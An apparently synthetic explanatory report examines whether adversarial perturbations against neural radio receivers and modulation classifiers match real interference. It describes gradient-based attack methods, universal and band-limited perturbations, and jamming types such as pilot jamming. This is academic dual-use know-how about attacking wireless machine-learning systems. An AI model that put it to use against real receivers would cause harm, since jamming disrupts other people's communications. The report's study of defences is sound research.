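# Adversarial perturbations and real radio interference: whether they match and how to tell them apart

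## Radio interference, adversarial perturbations and what it means for them to match

A growing number of experimental radio receivers use neural networks to recognise the type of signal received, estimate how transmission changed it, and convert it back into bits. Engineers used to program these tasks by hand. Someone with access to such a network can use an optimisation algorithm to find an adversarial perturbation, which is a small signal that causes an error when added to the network's input. Random noise of the same power would usually have little effect. Researchers know this weakness best from image recognition.

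Interference is any unwanted signal that reaches a radio receiver from another source. It may be accidental, like a neighbour's Wi-Fi, or deliberate, in which case engineers call it jamming. An adversarial perturbation and a jamming signal both add an extra waveform to the wanted one. Because of this similarity, a network's failure under perturbation might predict how it will fail under interference, and a jammer might be able to send the perturbation. Whether either inference holds depends on what "match" means.

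### What a receiver works with

A radio signal is a fast oscillation, the carrier, whose strength and timing the transmitter varies to send information. The receiver removes the carrier by shifting the signal down to around zero frequency, and records the rest as IQ samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, I ("in-phase") and Q ("quadrature"), which give the sizes of a cosine wave and a sine wave. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software-defined radio (radio in which software does most of the signal processing), shows that the pair carries the same information as an amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and a phase, tan⁻¹(Q/I). A receiver sampling at 2 MHz produces two million pairs every second. Many of the networks discussed in this report take these raw numbers as input.

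A transmitter sends bits as a sequence of symbols, each chosen from a small set of allowed combinations of amplitude and phase. The choice of set is called the modulation. BPSK has two opposite phases and carries one bit per symbol, QPSK has four phases and carries two bits, and 16-QAM has sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase and carries four. Plotted with I on one axis and Q on the other, the allowed symbols form a constellation. Gaussian noise, the standard model of random noise from a receiver's own circuits, spreads the received points evenly around each ideal point, as PySDR's *Digital Modulation* illustrates. An error occurs when a point crosses the boundary between its ideal point and a neighbouring one. The points of 16-QAM are closer together, so it needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) than QPSK. Engineers state power ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the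 base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 dB means ten times the power, −10 dB a tenth, and 3 dB about double.

Between the antennas, the signal weakens, picks up a delay that rotates the whole constellation by an unknown angle, and overlaps with its own echoes from walls and vehicles. The echoes reinforce one another at some frequencies and cancel at others, in a pattern that shifts when anything moves. This effect is called fading. On one narrow frequency, all these changes amount to multiplying the signal by a single complex number h, so a transmitted symbol x arrives as y = hx + n, where n is noise. The transmitter also sends pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows. The receiver divides a received pilot by its known value to estimate h, then uses the estimate to undo the rotation and scaling of nearby data symbols.

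Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G extend this to wide channels with OFDM (orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing), which sends data on many narrow subcarriers in parallel. A transmission fills a grid, with subcarriers along one axis and successive OFDM symbols along the other, and each cell holds one data symbol or one pilot. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (Pirayesh and Zeng, 2021) describes the steps in a Wi-Fi link. The transmitter scrambles the bits, adds an error-correcting code, maps the result to symbols, places symbols and pilots on the subcarriers, and converts the grid to a waveform with an inverse Fourier transform. It also copies the end of each OFDM symbol to the front, which gives echoes time to die down, and starts the packet with a fixed preamble. The receiver uses the preamble to find the start of the packet, correct its own frequency and estimate h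 on every subcarrier. It then converts the waveform back to the grid, divides out the channel, reads off the bits and runs the decoder. Each step depends on the one before, so an error in a few preamble or pilot cells can spoil many data cells.

A neural receiver replaces the middle of that chain, from channel estimation to the first soft guesses at the bits, with one trained network. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) studies two such receivers for 5G. Most of the worked numbers below come from its set-up, which has two receive antennas, 14 OFDM symbols and 128 subcarriers, or 2 × 14 × 128 = 3,584 complex values per block.

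### The shapes of interference

Engineers usually describe interference by where its energy lies in time and frequency, and look at it on a spectrogram, a plot of power against both. Thermal noise covers the whole plot evenly and has no pattern.

An impulse is brief in time and therefore wide in frequency. It may come from electrical switching or from a jammer that works in bursts. *SKANet* (2026), a paper on recognising jammers of satellite navigation, describes pulse jamming as high-power bursts at specific intervals. A steady tone has all its power on one frequency, so it appears on a time-frequency plot as a thin line along the time axis. A chirp appears as a slanting line because its frequency slides across the band. The chirps in *The S-ICDF Dataset* (2026), a simulated collection of interference signals, cover between 2 and 20 MHz and take 0.025 to 2.5 milliseconds per sweep.

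Much everyday interference is ordinary traffic from other devices. Wi-Fi devices check for other transmissions before they send, but two devices in range of the same access point may be out of range of each other. Neither then detects the other, and their packets collide at the access point. Neighbouring channels can also interfere because they overlap. Pirayesh and Zeng count 14 Wi-Fi channels in the 2.4 GHz band, each 20 MHz wide, of which only three can operate side by side without overlap. This interference has all the structure of a communication signal (a constellation, a preamble, pilots) but is not synchronised with the wanted signal. Microwave ovens work in the same band, and according to PySDR, one with a leaking door will also jam Wi-Fi.

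Deliberate jamming ranges from crude to precise. *An Anti-Interference AFDM System* (2025) describes wideband or "barrage" jamming as covering the entire channel and in effect raising the background noise. *GAC-KAN* (2026) describes noise over part of the band as a block in the spectrogram that runs the length of the signal but has a limited height. Pilot jamming puts its power only on the cells that carry pilots, which corrupts the estimate of h that the data cells depend on. A variant tries to cancel the preamble by sending an inverted copy of it. Pirayesh and Zeng rate such attacks as efficient but hard to carry out, because the jammer has to match the link's timing and frequency and does not know the channel its own signal will pass through.

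How much ordinary interference a receiver can tolerate depends on the structure of that interference. In experiments that Pirayesh and Zeng report, a Wi-Fi link under broadband jamming lost every packet at a point where the signal and jammer were within 4 dB of each other in power. When the jammer concentrated all its power on a single subcarrier 312.5 kHz wide, Wi-Fi kept working until the jammer was 19 dB stronger than the signal. This difference of at least 15 dB involved no neural network or optimisation, so adversarial perturbations are not the only signals whose structure has a large effect at equal power.

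One plot is also not enough to identify a signal. *JSR-GFNet* (2026), another study of satellite-navigation jammers, points out that signals that differ clearly in their IQ samples often have the same power spectrum as Gaussian noise. In *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms* (2026), a tone that switches on and off looks much like a GPS-like modulated signal in spectrogram features, but a filter that locks on to tones separates the two.

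### How an algorithm computes a perturbation

Write x for the network's input, as a long list of IQ samples or grid cells, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The adversary looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of all the entries. The limit ε is thus a limit on power, which is why Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, call this norm the natural choice for wireless work. Image researchers more often cap the largest change to any single pixel. Sadeghi and Larsson also state the problem the other way round, as a search for the weakest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

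Neither version has an exact solution for a real network, so everyone approximates. The fast gradient method does it in one step. Near x the loss is roughly a straight slope, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g, where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises with each input value. The best δ of limited length on a straight slope points directly uphill:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the method for images in a slightly different form, ε·sign(g), which changes every pixel by the same amount. It argued that such a crude step works because neural networks behave too linearly to resist it.

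Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

δ(t+1) = Π[ δ(t) + α g(t) / ‖g(t)‖₂ ]

Here α is the step size, g(t) is the gradient at the current perturbed input, and Π shrinks the result to length ε if it is longer. The attacker increases the loss, but the method is called descent because this is the same as descending on the negative loss. Saini and colleagues start from random noise at the full power limit and take 100 steps of length ε/10. PGD became the standard method after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from up to 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The same paper describes the matching defence, adversarial training,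 which finds the worst perturbation within the limit at each training step and trains the network on it.

The fast gradient method and PGD as written here both produce a perturbation for one particular input. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern v that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it by two conditions, where k(x) is the label the classifier gives to x:

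‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − τ

So v has to be weak and change the label for at least a share 1 − τ of inputs drawn at random. Their algorithm goes through a sample of inputs. Whenever v does not change an input's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra perturbation that does, then shrinks v back to the limit. Universal perturbations are useful in radio because, unlike input-specific ones, they don't require knowing what the other transmitter is about to send.

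### Measuring power and controlling for it

Sadeghi and Larsson introduced the measure that most of the radio literature now uses, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the wanted signal. They paired it with a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). In decibels, PNR = PSR + SNR, so a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB on a signal with an SNR of 10 dB is as strong as the noise. They regard a perturbation at or below the noise level as more or less imperceptible to the receiver. This criterion considers only power, however, and a test designed to look for a particular pattern can detect it even when it is weaker than the noise.

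The PSR sets the limit ε in the optimisation. For a signal of N complex values with an average power of 1 per value, ε² = N · 10^(PSR/10). With Saini and colleagues' 3,584 values, a PSR of −10 dB gives an ε² of 358.4 and an ε of about 18.9.

Readers have to check where a paper measures the perturbation's power. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) measures it at the receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, cap the power that the adversary transmits, before distance and fading reduce it. An attack with the same power limit in decibels is therefore much easier in the first case.

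A drop in accuracy at some PSR does not by itself show that a perturbation's structure matters, because any signal will break a receiver if it is strong enough. To test this, the experimenter runs a matched-power control, replacing the perturbation with random noise η scaled to the same length, δ = ε η / ‖η‖₂. A stricter control shuffles the perturbation's entries, which keeps every value but changes their order. If the original does far more damage than the control, its structure is responsible. The control also helps identify failed attacks, which might otherwise make a receiver look robust. When Saini and colleagues ran PGD on the error at a receiver's final output, after its error-correcting decoder, the result was about as harmful as equal-power noise. They traced this to the gradient vanishing inside the decoder.

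### What the air does to a perturbation

Everything so far adds δ straight to the network's input. A real interferer has its own antenna in its own place, and its signal passes through its own channel. Kim and colleagues write the received signal as

y = H_t x + H_a δ + n

where H_t is the channel from the legitimate transmitter, H_a the channel from the adversary, and n noise. (Where echoes spread over several samples, each product becomes a sum over delays. Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *PyJama*, a software library for simulating jammers, use that fuller form.) The network's input changes by H_a δ, which is not what the algorithm computed unless the adversary knew H_a and allowed for it. Kim and colleagues observe that even slight fading or path loss can leave the perturbation just too weak, or tilt it towards a direction that no longer fools the classifier. Direct addition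 at the receiver is, they say, the best case for the adversary, and it was the usual assumption in the work before theirs.

A typical simulation therefore hands the perturbation several things for nothing:

- It knows the channel H_a, or leaves it out of the equation altogether.
- It arrives with the right phase. On a locally linear network, a phase error of θ multiplies the intended push by cos θ. An error of 60° halves it, 90° removes it, and at 180° the perturbation makes the correct answer more secure.
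- It arrives on time and on frequency. In OFDM, a delay of one sample turns the phase through a full circle from one edge of the band to the other. A carrier of 3.5 GHz that is wrong by one part in a million is wrong by 3.5 kHz, and during the half millisecond that 14 OFDM symbols last at a subcarrier spacing of 30 kHz, the perturbation turns through one and three-quarter circles.
- It fits the message, and often the exact noise as well, since the gradient depends on the input it is computed for.
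- It comes from someone who has the network's weights.

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) acknowledged that their first attack was limited by the assumptions that the attacker knows the input, is synchronised with the transmitter and knows the model, and they then tried to relax each one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out that someone attacking an online image classifier can usually submit pictures and read the answers, whereas a wireless adversary has no direct access to the receiver's input and cannot query its network.

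Real transmitters and receivers also change the waveform. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lists non-linear distortion, added noise, mismatched sample rates, and offsets in timing, frequency, phase and amplitude, any of which can drift over time. Simulated data often leaves some of these out. They affect both the perturbation and the wanted signal, but a receiver has pilots and a preamble to help it correct the wanted signal and is not designed to correct the perturbation.

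### Three separate questions

Papers in this field tend to run together three questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

One way a perturbation can match real interference is in form, meaning that it looks like some interference that radios receive. To check this, researchers can compare the two signals' spectra, constellations, amplitude statistics and positions on the OFDM grid. A resemblance in one plot is weak evidence, because a pulsed tone can easily pass for a modulated signal in one representation and not in another.

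A perturbation is realisable if a transmitter could produce it at the receiver. This depends partly on timing and knowledge, as above, and partly on geometry. Saini and colleagues let the perturbation take any value at each of two receive antennas. A jammer with one antenna that keeps to the OFDM format can choose only half as many numbers, 1,792, because the second receive antenna gets the same transmission through a different channel. This link between antennas also helps the defender. Ulbricht and colleagues simulate receivers that estimate the jammer's channel during deliberately silent cells and then cancel whatever arrives from that direction. Saini and colleagues state that they establish a vulnerability of the receiver model, not a realisable attack over the air, meaning one with signals actually sent between antennas. The proper evidence on this point comes from experiments with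 radio hardware, which do exist.

Computed perturbations and radio interference match in function if a network's resistance to one predicts its resistance to the other. Training a receiver on perturbations to make a sturdier product assumes that the resistance carries over to noise, tones and other users' packets, while training it on noise for security assumes the reverse.

The three kinds of match can easily occur separately. Barrage jamming looks just like thermal noise, and anyone with a transmitter can produce it. Optimised perturbations often concentrate their power on the pilots. Such a perturbation resembles pilot jamming in form, but its effect may depend on a phase that no jammer could control. Two signals that look nothing alike might also break a receiver for the same reason, in which case training against one would help with the other.

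### How little of random noise points the wrong way

A simple calculation explains why a network can tolerate noise but fail under a much weaker perturbation. If a random vector in d real dimensions has length ε and no preferred direction, its squared components along any d perpendicular axes add up to ε². By symmetry, each has the same average, so the average power along any fixed direction is ε²/d. The network is most fragile in the direction of the gradient g. A perturbation aimed along g puts all its power in that direction, while noise of equal power puts only 1/d of its power there on average, and half the time pushes the loss down instead of up.

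Saini and colleagues' 3,584 complex values are equivalent to 7,168 real ones. Noise with the same total power as a perturbation aimed in the worst direction therefore has 10 · log₁₀(7,168) ≈ 38.6 dB less power in that direction. To match the perturbation in that direction, the noise would need about 85 times the amplitude, since √7,168 ≈ 84.7.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves in general that, for linear classifiers with d-dimensional inputs, random noise must with high probability be on the order of √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. A worked example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) put the factor at 15 or more for d = 2,500. The figure of 15 is below √2,500 = 50 partly because noise counts as harmful in that example once it changes the label 1% of the time.

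Fawzi and colleagues also treat cases between the two extremes, which might include a transmitter with limited freedom. If the adversary can only optimise within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor becomes √(d/m), so control over one per cent of the dimensions reduces it to 10 for any d. Real interference does not occupy random subspaces, though. Pilot jamming covers few cells, but they are the ones the receiver relies on most, so counting dimensions could badly understate its effect.

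All of this assumes that the network is locally linear, meaning that its loss changes at a constant rate over the whole length of the perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to non-linear classifiers only where the boundary between classes curves very little, and the permitted curvature shrinks as d grows. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations align less with the gradient as they get larger, and that some point against it.

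Measured gaps can be much smaller than 38.6 dB. For one of the neural receivers that Saini and colleagues tested, their best perturbation spoiled half of all blocks at a PSR of −10 dB, and Gaussian noise did the same at −1.5 dB, a gap of 8.5 dB. One reason is that they computed the perturbation on one set of channels and tested it on others, so it no longer pointed in the worst direction. Another is that noise at −1.5 dB is nearly as strong as the signal, far too strong for a linear approximation to hold. It disturbs the decisions on 2,784 coded bits at once, so it can spoil a block without pointing in the worst direction.

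## Modulation classifiers: the spectrum and constellation of a perturbation

A modulation classifier is a neural network that identifies a signal's modulation from a short run of IQ samples. Regulators use modulation recognition to monitor the spectrum, and eavesdroppers use it because they can't read the bits without knowing the modulation. Sadeghi and Larsson were the first to attack such a network with adversarial perturbations, in the 2018 paper that introduced the PSR.

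Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network, using RML2016.10a, a public dataset that much of the later work also uses. The dataset holds 220,000 simulated signals in eleven modulations, at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal is 128 IQ samples, or 256 numbers. For each signal, they computed the gradient towards every possible wrong label, searched along each gradient for the shortest step that changed the network's answer, and kept the shortest of these steps. Perturbations about as strong as the noise could make the network misclassify every signal, and much weaker ones still lowered its accuracy considerably.

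Random noise has to be far stronger than an adversarial perturbation to do similar harm. In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) attacked a variant of the same network using the cleanest signals in the same dataset. Gaussian noise needed about 28 dB more power than a fast-gradient perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB to cause a similar loss of accuracy. The dimension count in the previous section gives a gap of 10 · log₁₀(256) ≈ 24 dB. The measured gap may be larger because the network was trained on noisy signals, some with noise up to a hundred times as strong as the signal, but never on perturbed ones.

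Sadeghi and Larsson also computed a universal perturbation, using principal component analysis to find the direction that the gradients of many signals have most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB it halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power reduced accuracy much less. They then computed a pattern on a different network and shifted it by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the start. The shifted pattern worked almost as well. This attacker needed neither the target's weights nor exact timing, although the pattern still reached the network's input without passing through a channel of its own.

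A circular shift changes the phase of every frequency component in the pattern but not each component's power. If shifting the pattern hardly changes the damage, its frequencies may cause much of that damage, and ordinary interference at those frequencies might do the same. Sadeghi and Larsson's control can't test this, because its Gaussian noise matched the pattern only in power. A better test would use noise filtered to have the pattern's spectrum.

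### How much of the energy falls outside the signal's band

*Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) examined the spectrum directly. Its simulated signals have a symbol rate of 1 MHz and a sampling rate of 8 MHz, and each is 128 samples long. A Fourier transform therefore splits a perturbation into 128 frequency bins, 62.5 kHz apart. The measure is the out-spectrum energy ratio:

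R = Σ |S(i)|² over the bins outside the signal's band ÷ Σ |S(i)|² over all bins

where S(i) is the perturbation's component in bin i. A follow-up by Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, uses essentially the same ratio in decibels and spells out which bins count. The edge of the band is at bin B·N/f_s, where B is the bandwidth, N the number of samples and f_s the sampling rate. Here that is 1 × 128 / 8 = 16. Bins 0 to 15 hold the frequencies from zero up to the edge, bins 113 to 127 hold the matching negative frequencies, and the 97 bins in between are outside.

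The fast gradient method, PGD and a universal perturbation each put between a quarter and a third of their energy outside. The 2022 paper's frequency-domain attack put about one hundredth there.

For comparison, white noise has the same average energy in every bin, so 97/128 of its energy, or about 76%, would fall outside the band. A properly filtered transmission would have almost no energy there. At a symbol rate of 1 MHz, it extends between 0.5 and 1 MHz to each side of the centre, depending on how sharply the transmitter filters it, and the formula counts the full 1 MHz as inside. The standard perturbations fall between the two. Their energy is six to nine times as dense inside the band as outside, so they are far from white noise, but a well-built transmitter would not leak a quarter of its power into neighbouring frequencies.

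Part of the leakage comes from how the perturbations are computed. The 2022 paper attributes the high frequencies to abrupt changes that attacks make in the time domain. The sign form of the fast gradient method, for example, turns any smooth curve into jumps between +ε and −ε. Flattening a pure tone into a square wave moves 19% of its power to higher frequencies. Each sample of the perturbation can also take only the four values (±ε, ±ε), so on a constellation diagram the perturbation by itself looks like QPSK. It is still not a QPSK transmission, and a match in the spectrum calls for the same caution.

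*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also measured the spectrum, by passing signals and perturbations from RML2016.10a through a narrow low-pass filter. On average, the filter kept 64% of the clean signals' energy (−1.94 dB) and 57% of the perturbations' (−2.47 dB). Its frequency response implies that it would keep only about 9% of white noise's energy. By this measure, the perturbations are much closer to the clean signals than to white noise. The paper describes attack signals as spread widely over frequency, which is true in comparison with the clean signals.

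The averages include one anomalous modulation, AM-SSB, for which the filter kept only about 10% (−9.79 dB) of the "clean" signal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that a symmetric filter suits a one-sided signal badly. Maroto and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They say the AM-SSB examples in RML2016.10a contain only Gaussian noise, and the filter result is what one would expect from noise. Without that class, the filter keeps about 77% of the clean energy and 57% of the perturbations' energy, so the difference is real but modest.

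A third measurement seems to show the opposite. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes the energy of a standard perturbation as uniform across the whole band. Its dataset, HisarMod2019.1, has 26 modulations and is sampled at only twice the symbol rate. A filter that passed 135 kHz out of 200 kHz reduced the perturbation-to-signal power ratio of four standard attacks by 1.25 to 1.59 dB. White noise would lose 10 · log₁₀(200/135) ≈ 1.7 dB, so the standard perturbations in this case are close to white.

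| Source | What counts as the signal's band | Standard perturbations inside it | White noise inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* | 2 of 8 MHz | 67–75% | 24% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | Passband of a narrow low-pass filter | 57% | about 9% |
| Wen and colleagues | 135 of 200 kHz | 69–75% | 68% |

The 2022 paper and Wen and colleagues found nearly the same share of energy inside the band, but that share means opposite things in the two experiments. At a sampling rate of twice the symbol rate, the signal fills two thirds of the spectrum. White noise would therefore also have about two thirds of its energy inside the band, so the measure is barely useful for distinguishing a perturbation from white noise. An out-of-band share is only informative when compared with the share that white noise would have at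 the same sampling rate.

### Attacks that stay inside the band

Most work on shaping a perturbation's spectrum assumes that the attacker is the transmitter itself, rather than the jammer of the previous section. The transmitter perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misreads the modulation, while the intended receiver can still decode the message. The perturbation leaves the same antenna as the signal and passes through the same channel, so it already has the right timing and phase relative to the signal. This makes it much easier to produce in practice than a jammer's perturbation. It also isn't interference in the usual sense, because it doesn't come from another source.

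DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, explain why perturbations in this setting drift away from the signal's main lobe, the central hump of its spectrum. They train a network to alter the transmitted signal so as to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α·L_adv + β·L_comm + γ·L_power

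The adversarial loss is L_adv = −log(1 − p), where p is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation. The communication loss L_comm multiplies the intended receiver's bit error rate by the distance between the clean and the altered symbols. The power loss is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's. When DelVecchio and colleagues gave weight only to the communication loss, the perturbation acquired strong side lobes. This loss does not penalize them as long as the intended receiver, which filters its input, can still decode the bits. The eavesdropper in this experiment samples a wider band, so its classifier also receives the energy in the side lobes, which can mislead it with almost no effect on the message.

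An eavesdropper could remove most of that energy with a filter, or notice that the spectrum looks wrong. DelVecchio and colleagues therefore replaced the power loss with a spectral deception loss, which takes the Fourier transforms of the original signal and of the perturbation and measures how far apart they are. In one version the measure is the mean squared error,

L_dec = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

with yᵢ from the signal and ŷᵢ from the perturbation. The other version uses the Huber loss, which also squares small differences but lets large ones count only in proportion to their size, so a few extreme bins don't dominate. The squared error improved the shape of the perturbation's spectrum only slightly. The Huber loss brought it much more clearly inside the main lobe.

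A perturbation that exactly copied the signal would score perfectly on this loss, but it would only make the transmission stronger. Consistent with this, when DelVecchio and colleagues trained on the squared-error version alone, the bit error rate went to the theoretical value for an unaltered signal. The adversarial loss has to move the solution away from that copy, and the final spectrum depends on how the two losses are weighted. DelVecchio and colleagues also judged success mostly by looking at the spectra, which they say may show whether a human operator would notice the attack, but not whether a trained detector would.

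Wen and colleagues constrain the perturbation directly by filtering the gradient to the signal's band at each step of PGD. They also constrain it in time, using a heat map of how much each part of the signal affects the classifier's decision. They keep the perturbation only where the map exceeds 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting perturbation loses only 0.27 dB in the 135 kHz filter, so about 94% of its energy is inside the band. The remaining 6% probably comes from the method, because taking the sign of the filtered gradient and cutting pieces out of the waveform both reintroduce jumps.

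Zhang, Fu and colleagues avoid most of this by optimising the spectrum itself. They allow non-zero values only in the signal's bins, convert the spectrum into a waveform to test it on the classifier, and adjust the spectrum using the gradient. When they added perturbations at the receiver's input, the standard attacks put at least 22% of their energy outside the band (an out-of-band ratio above −6.64 dB), while theirs put 1.7% there (−17.62 dB). When they instead perturbed the signal at the transmitter, before a simulated channel with fading and noise, the standard attacks put at least 44% of their energy outside the band, and a version of their method with one set of patterns for each modulation put 8% there.

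### What a realistic spectrum costs the attack

The constraint lowers the attack's success rate only slightly when the attacker knows the network. In Wen and colleagues' test at a PSR of −20 dB, ordinary PGD changed the classifier's answer for 97.65% of signals, and the constrained version did so for 92.84%. When the eavesdropper filtered its input, the success rate fell to 44.62% for ordinary PGD but only to 90.17% for the constrained attack. With other filter types, at bandwidths from 135 to 155 kHz, the constrained attack still succeeded on at least 88% of signals.

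Fawzi and colleagues' result on random subspaces would suggest that staying within the signal's band requires a larger increase in power. In the 2022 paper's set-up, that band contains 31 of the 128 bins. If the classifier were equally sensitive at every frequency, an attacker who kept to those bins would need √(128/31) ≈ 2 times the amplitude, or about 6 dB more power. But the standard perturbations already have two thirds to three quarters of their energy there. If that reflects where the gradient lies, removing the rest weakens the effect on a locally linear network by the equivalent of only 1.2 to 1.8 dB. The networks are most sensitive roughly where the signals are, as one would hope of a classifier that has learned to use the signal.

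Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of Communication Signal Adversarial Examples by Selectively Preserving Low-Frequency Components*, reached a similar conclusion from six attacks on two networks. They found that the low-frequency part of a perturbation was crucial in changing the prediction, and that an attacker could keep only that part, reduce the distortion and still succeed. Yet Wen and colleagues' filter more than halved the success of ordinary PGD while removing only about a quarter of its power. This is probably because an attack that can use the whole spectrum relies partly on frequencies outside the band and fails when the filter removes them, even though energy inside the band is enough to fool a network.

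Zhang, Fu and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to 15.86% with their band-limited attack, compared with 20.40% for PGD, but they needed 100 steps where PGD took 10. With 30 steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 17.74%. Their perturbations also transferred poorly. Accuracy was between 5% and 14% on the network each perturbation was computed for, but between 26% and 41% on four other networks. They describe this as overfitting, and had to compute perturbations on several networks at once to get better transfer than PGD. An attacker who doesn't have the eavesdropper's network would therefore have to give up more to keep the spectrum clean than the headline figures suggest.

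DelVecchio and colleagues found that, with the weights at α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, the Huber version caused many more bit errors at the intended receiver than the squared-error version. They reversed much of this increase by raising β to 0.8 and lowering the other two weights to 0.1, but the eavesdropper then recognised the modulation more often. This trade-off arises because a perturbation moved into the main lobe shares its frequencies with the signal, so neither the eavesdropper's filter nor the intended receiver can remove it.

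Filtering is still a reasonable defence against attackers who haven't planned for it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues combined a low-pass filter with random noise and raised accuracy under attack by about 19 percentage points for the fast gradient method and 18 for PGD. But Wen and colleagues' constrained attack shows that little of that protection may remain once the attacker accounts for the filter when calculating the perturbation.

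A newer defence uses knowledge of signals beyond their bandwidth. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to remove Gaussian noise from signals and placed it in front of a classifier of 24 modulations. Although the network's training included no adversarial perturbations, accuracy under PGD was at least 20.58% higher, in relative terms, than with adversarial training. A network that has learned what clean signals look like can remove many kinds of deviation from them, so this result doesn't imply that adversarial perturbations are a kind of Gaussian noise.

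### What a spectrum leaves out

The power spectrum of a signal of 128 complex samples keeps 128 powers and drops 128 phases, so it discards half of the information in the waveform. The phases determine whether a waveform with that spectrum is a QPSK transmission, a burst or filtered noise. A perturbation could have exactly the same power spectrum as a real transmission and still be something that no transmitter sends, with no constellation, symbol timing or preamble. The band-limited attacks show that a simple spectral check is easy to pass, but they don't show that the perturbations have become natural signals.

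Failing the check is more informative, because a perturbation with a quarter of its energy in neighbouring channels isn't an ordinary transmission in the same channel as the signal. It could still resemble some other kind of interference. Zhang, Fu and colleagues observed that universal perturbations have dense peaks in their spectra, whether or not the attack keeps to the band. A set of interfering tones would also produce peaks at fixed frequencies. If the perturbations are similar to sets of tones, that would help explain why Sadeghi and Larsson could shift their pattern in time, since shifting a tone changes only its phase. A fairly simple experiment could settle whether plain tones at those frequencies, with random phases, would do comparable damage.

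### The constellation as a yardstick

The spectrum can't show whether a perturbation makes one modulation really resemble another. To judge that, one can calculate the smallest change that turns one modulation into the other, which nobody can do for a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.

The calculation uses maximum likelihood, a method that picks the modulation under which the received signal would have been most probable. Suppose the receiver has recovered symbols r₁, r₂, …, r_K, and that the only disturbance is Gaussian noise of power σ². For a modulation M with |M| equally likely points s, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

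Σₖ log [ (1/|M|) Σₛ exp(−|rₖ − s|²/σ²) ]

When the noise is weak compared with the spacing of the points, the nearest point dominates the inner sum. The expression reduces to the sum over all symbols of −|rₖ − s*|²/σ², where s* is the point of M nearest to rₖ, minus K·log|M|. Its gradient with respect to rₖ is 2(s* − rₖ)/σ², which points towards s*. So the most efficient way to make a signal look like modulation M is to move every symbol towards the nearest point of M. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) points out that maximum likelihood is the optimal classifier if the statistics of the disturbance are known exactly. They rarely are, and the full calculation requires too much computation, so engineers turned to neural networks.

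This also shows how strong a perturbation must be before it changes the modulation in any physical sense. If the QPSK points are at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° and the BPSK points are at 0° and 180°, all at distance 1 from the centre, each QPSK point is 0.765 from the nearest BPSK point. The maximum-likelihood decision changes at about half that distance, 0.383. Its square is 0.146, so the PSR has to reach about −8 dB. Ignoring noise, the same calculation gives about −20 dB for 16-QAM and 64-QAM, whose points are much closer together.

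To compare a network with this yardstick, Maroto and colleagues simulated a dataset of sixteen digital modulations, with 10,000 signals per modulation and 1,024 samples per signal. The only disturbance is Gaussian noise at an SNR of 20 dB. The network classified every clean test signal correctly, but under PGD at a PSR of −20 dB its accuracy fell to 4.8%. That is less than the share of signals in any one modulation, about 6.25%, so the failures can't be confined to the dense constellations, where a perturbation at −20 dB might really turn one modulation into another. The network must also have failed on modulations such as BPSK or QPSK, which are still clearly recognisable by the yardstick at that level.

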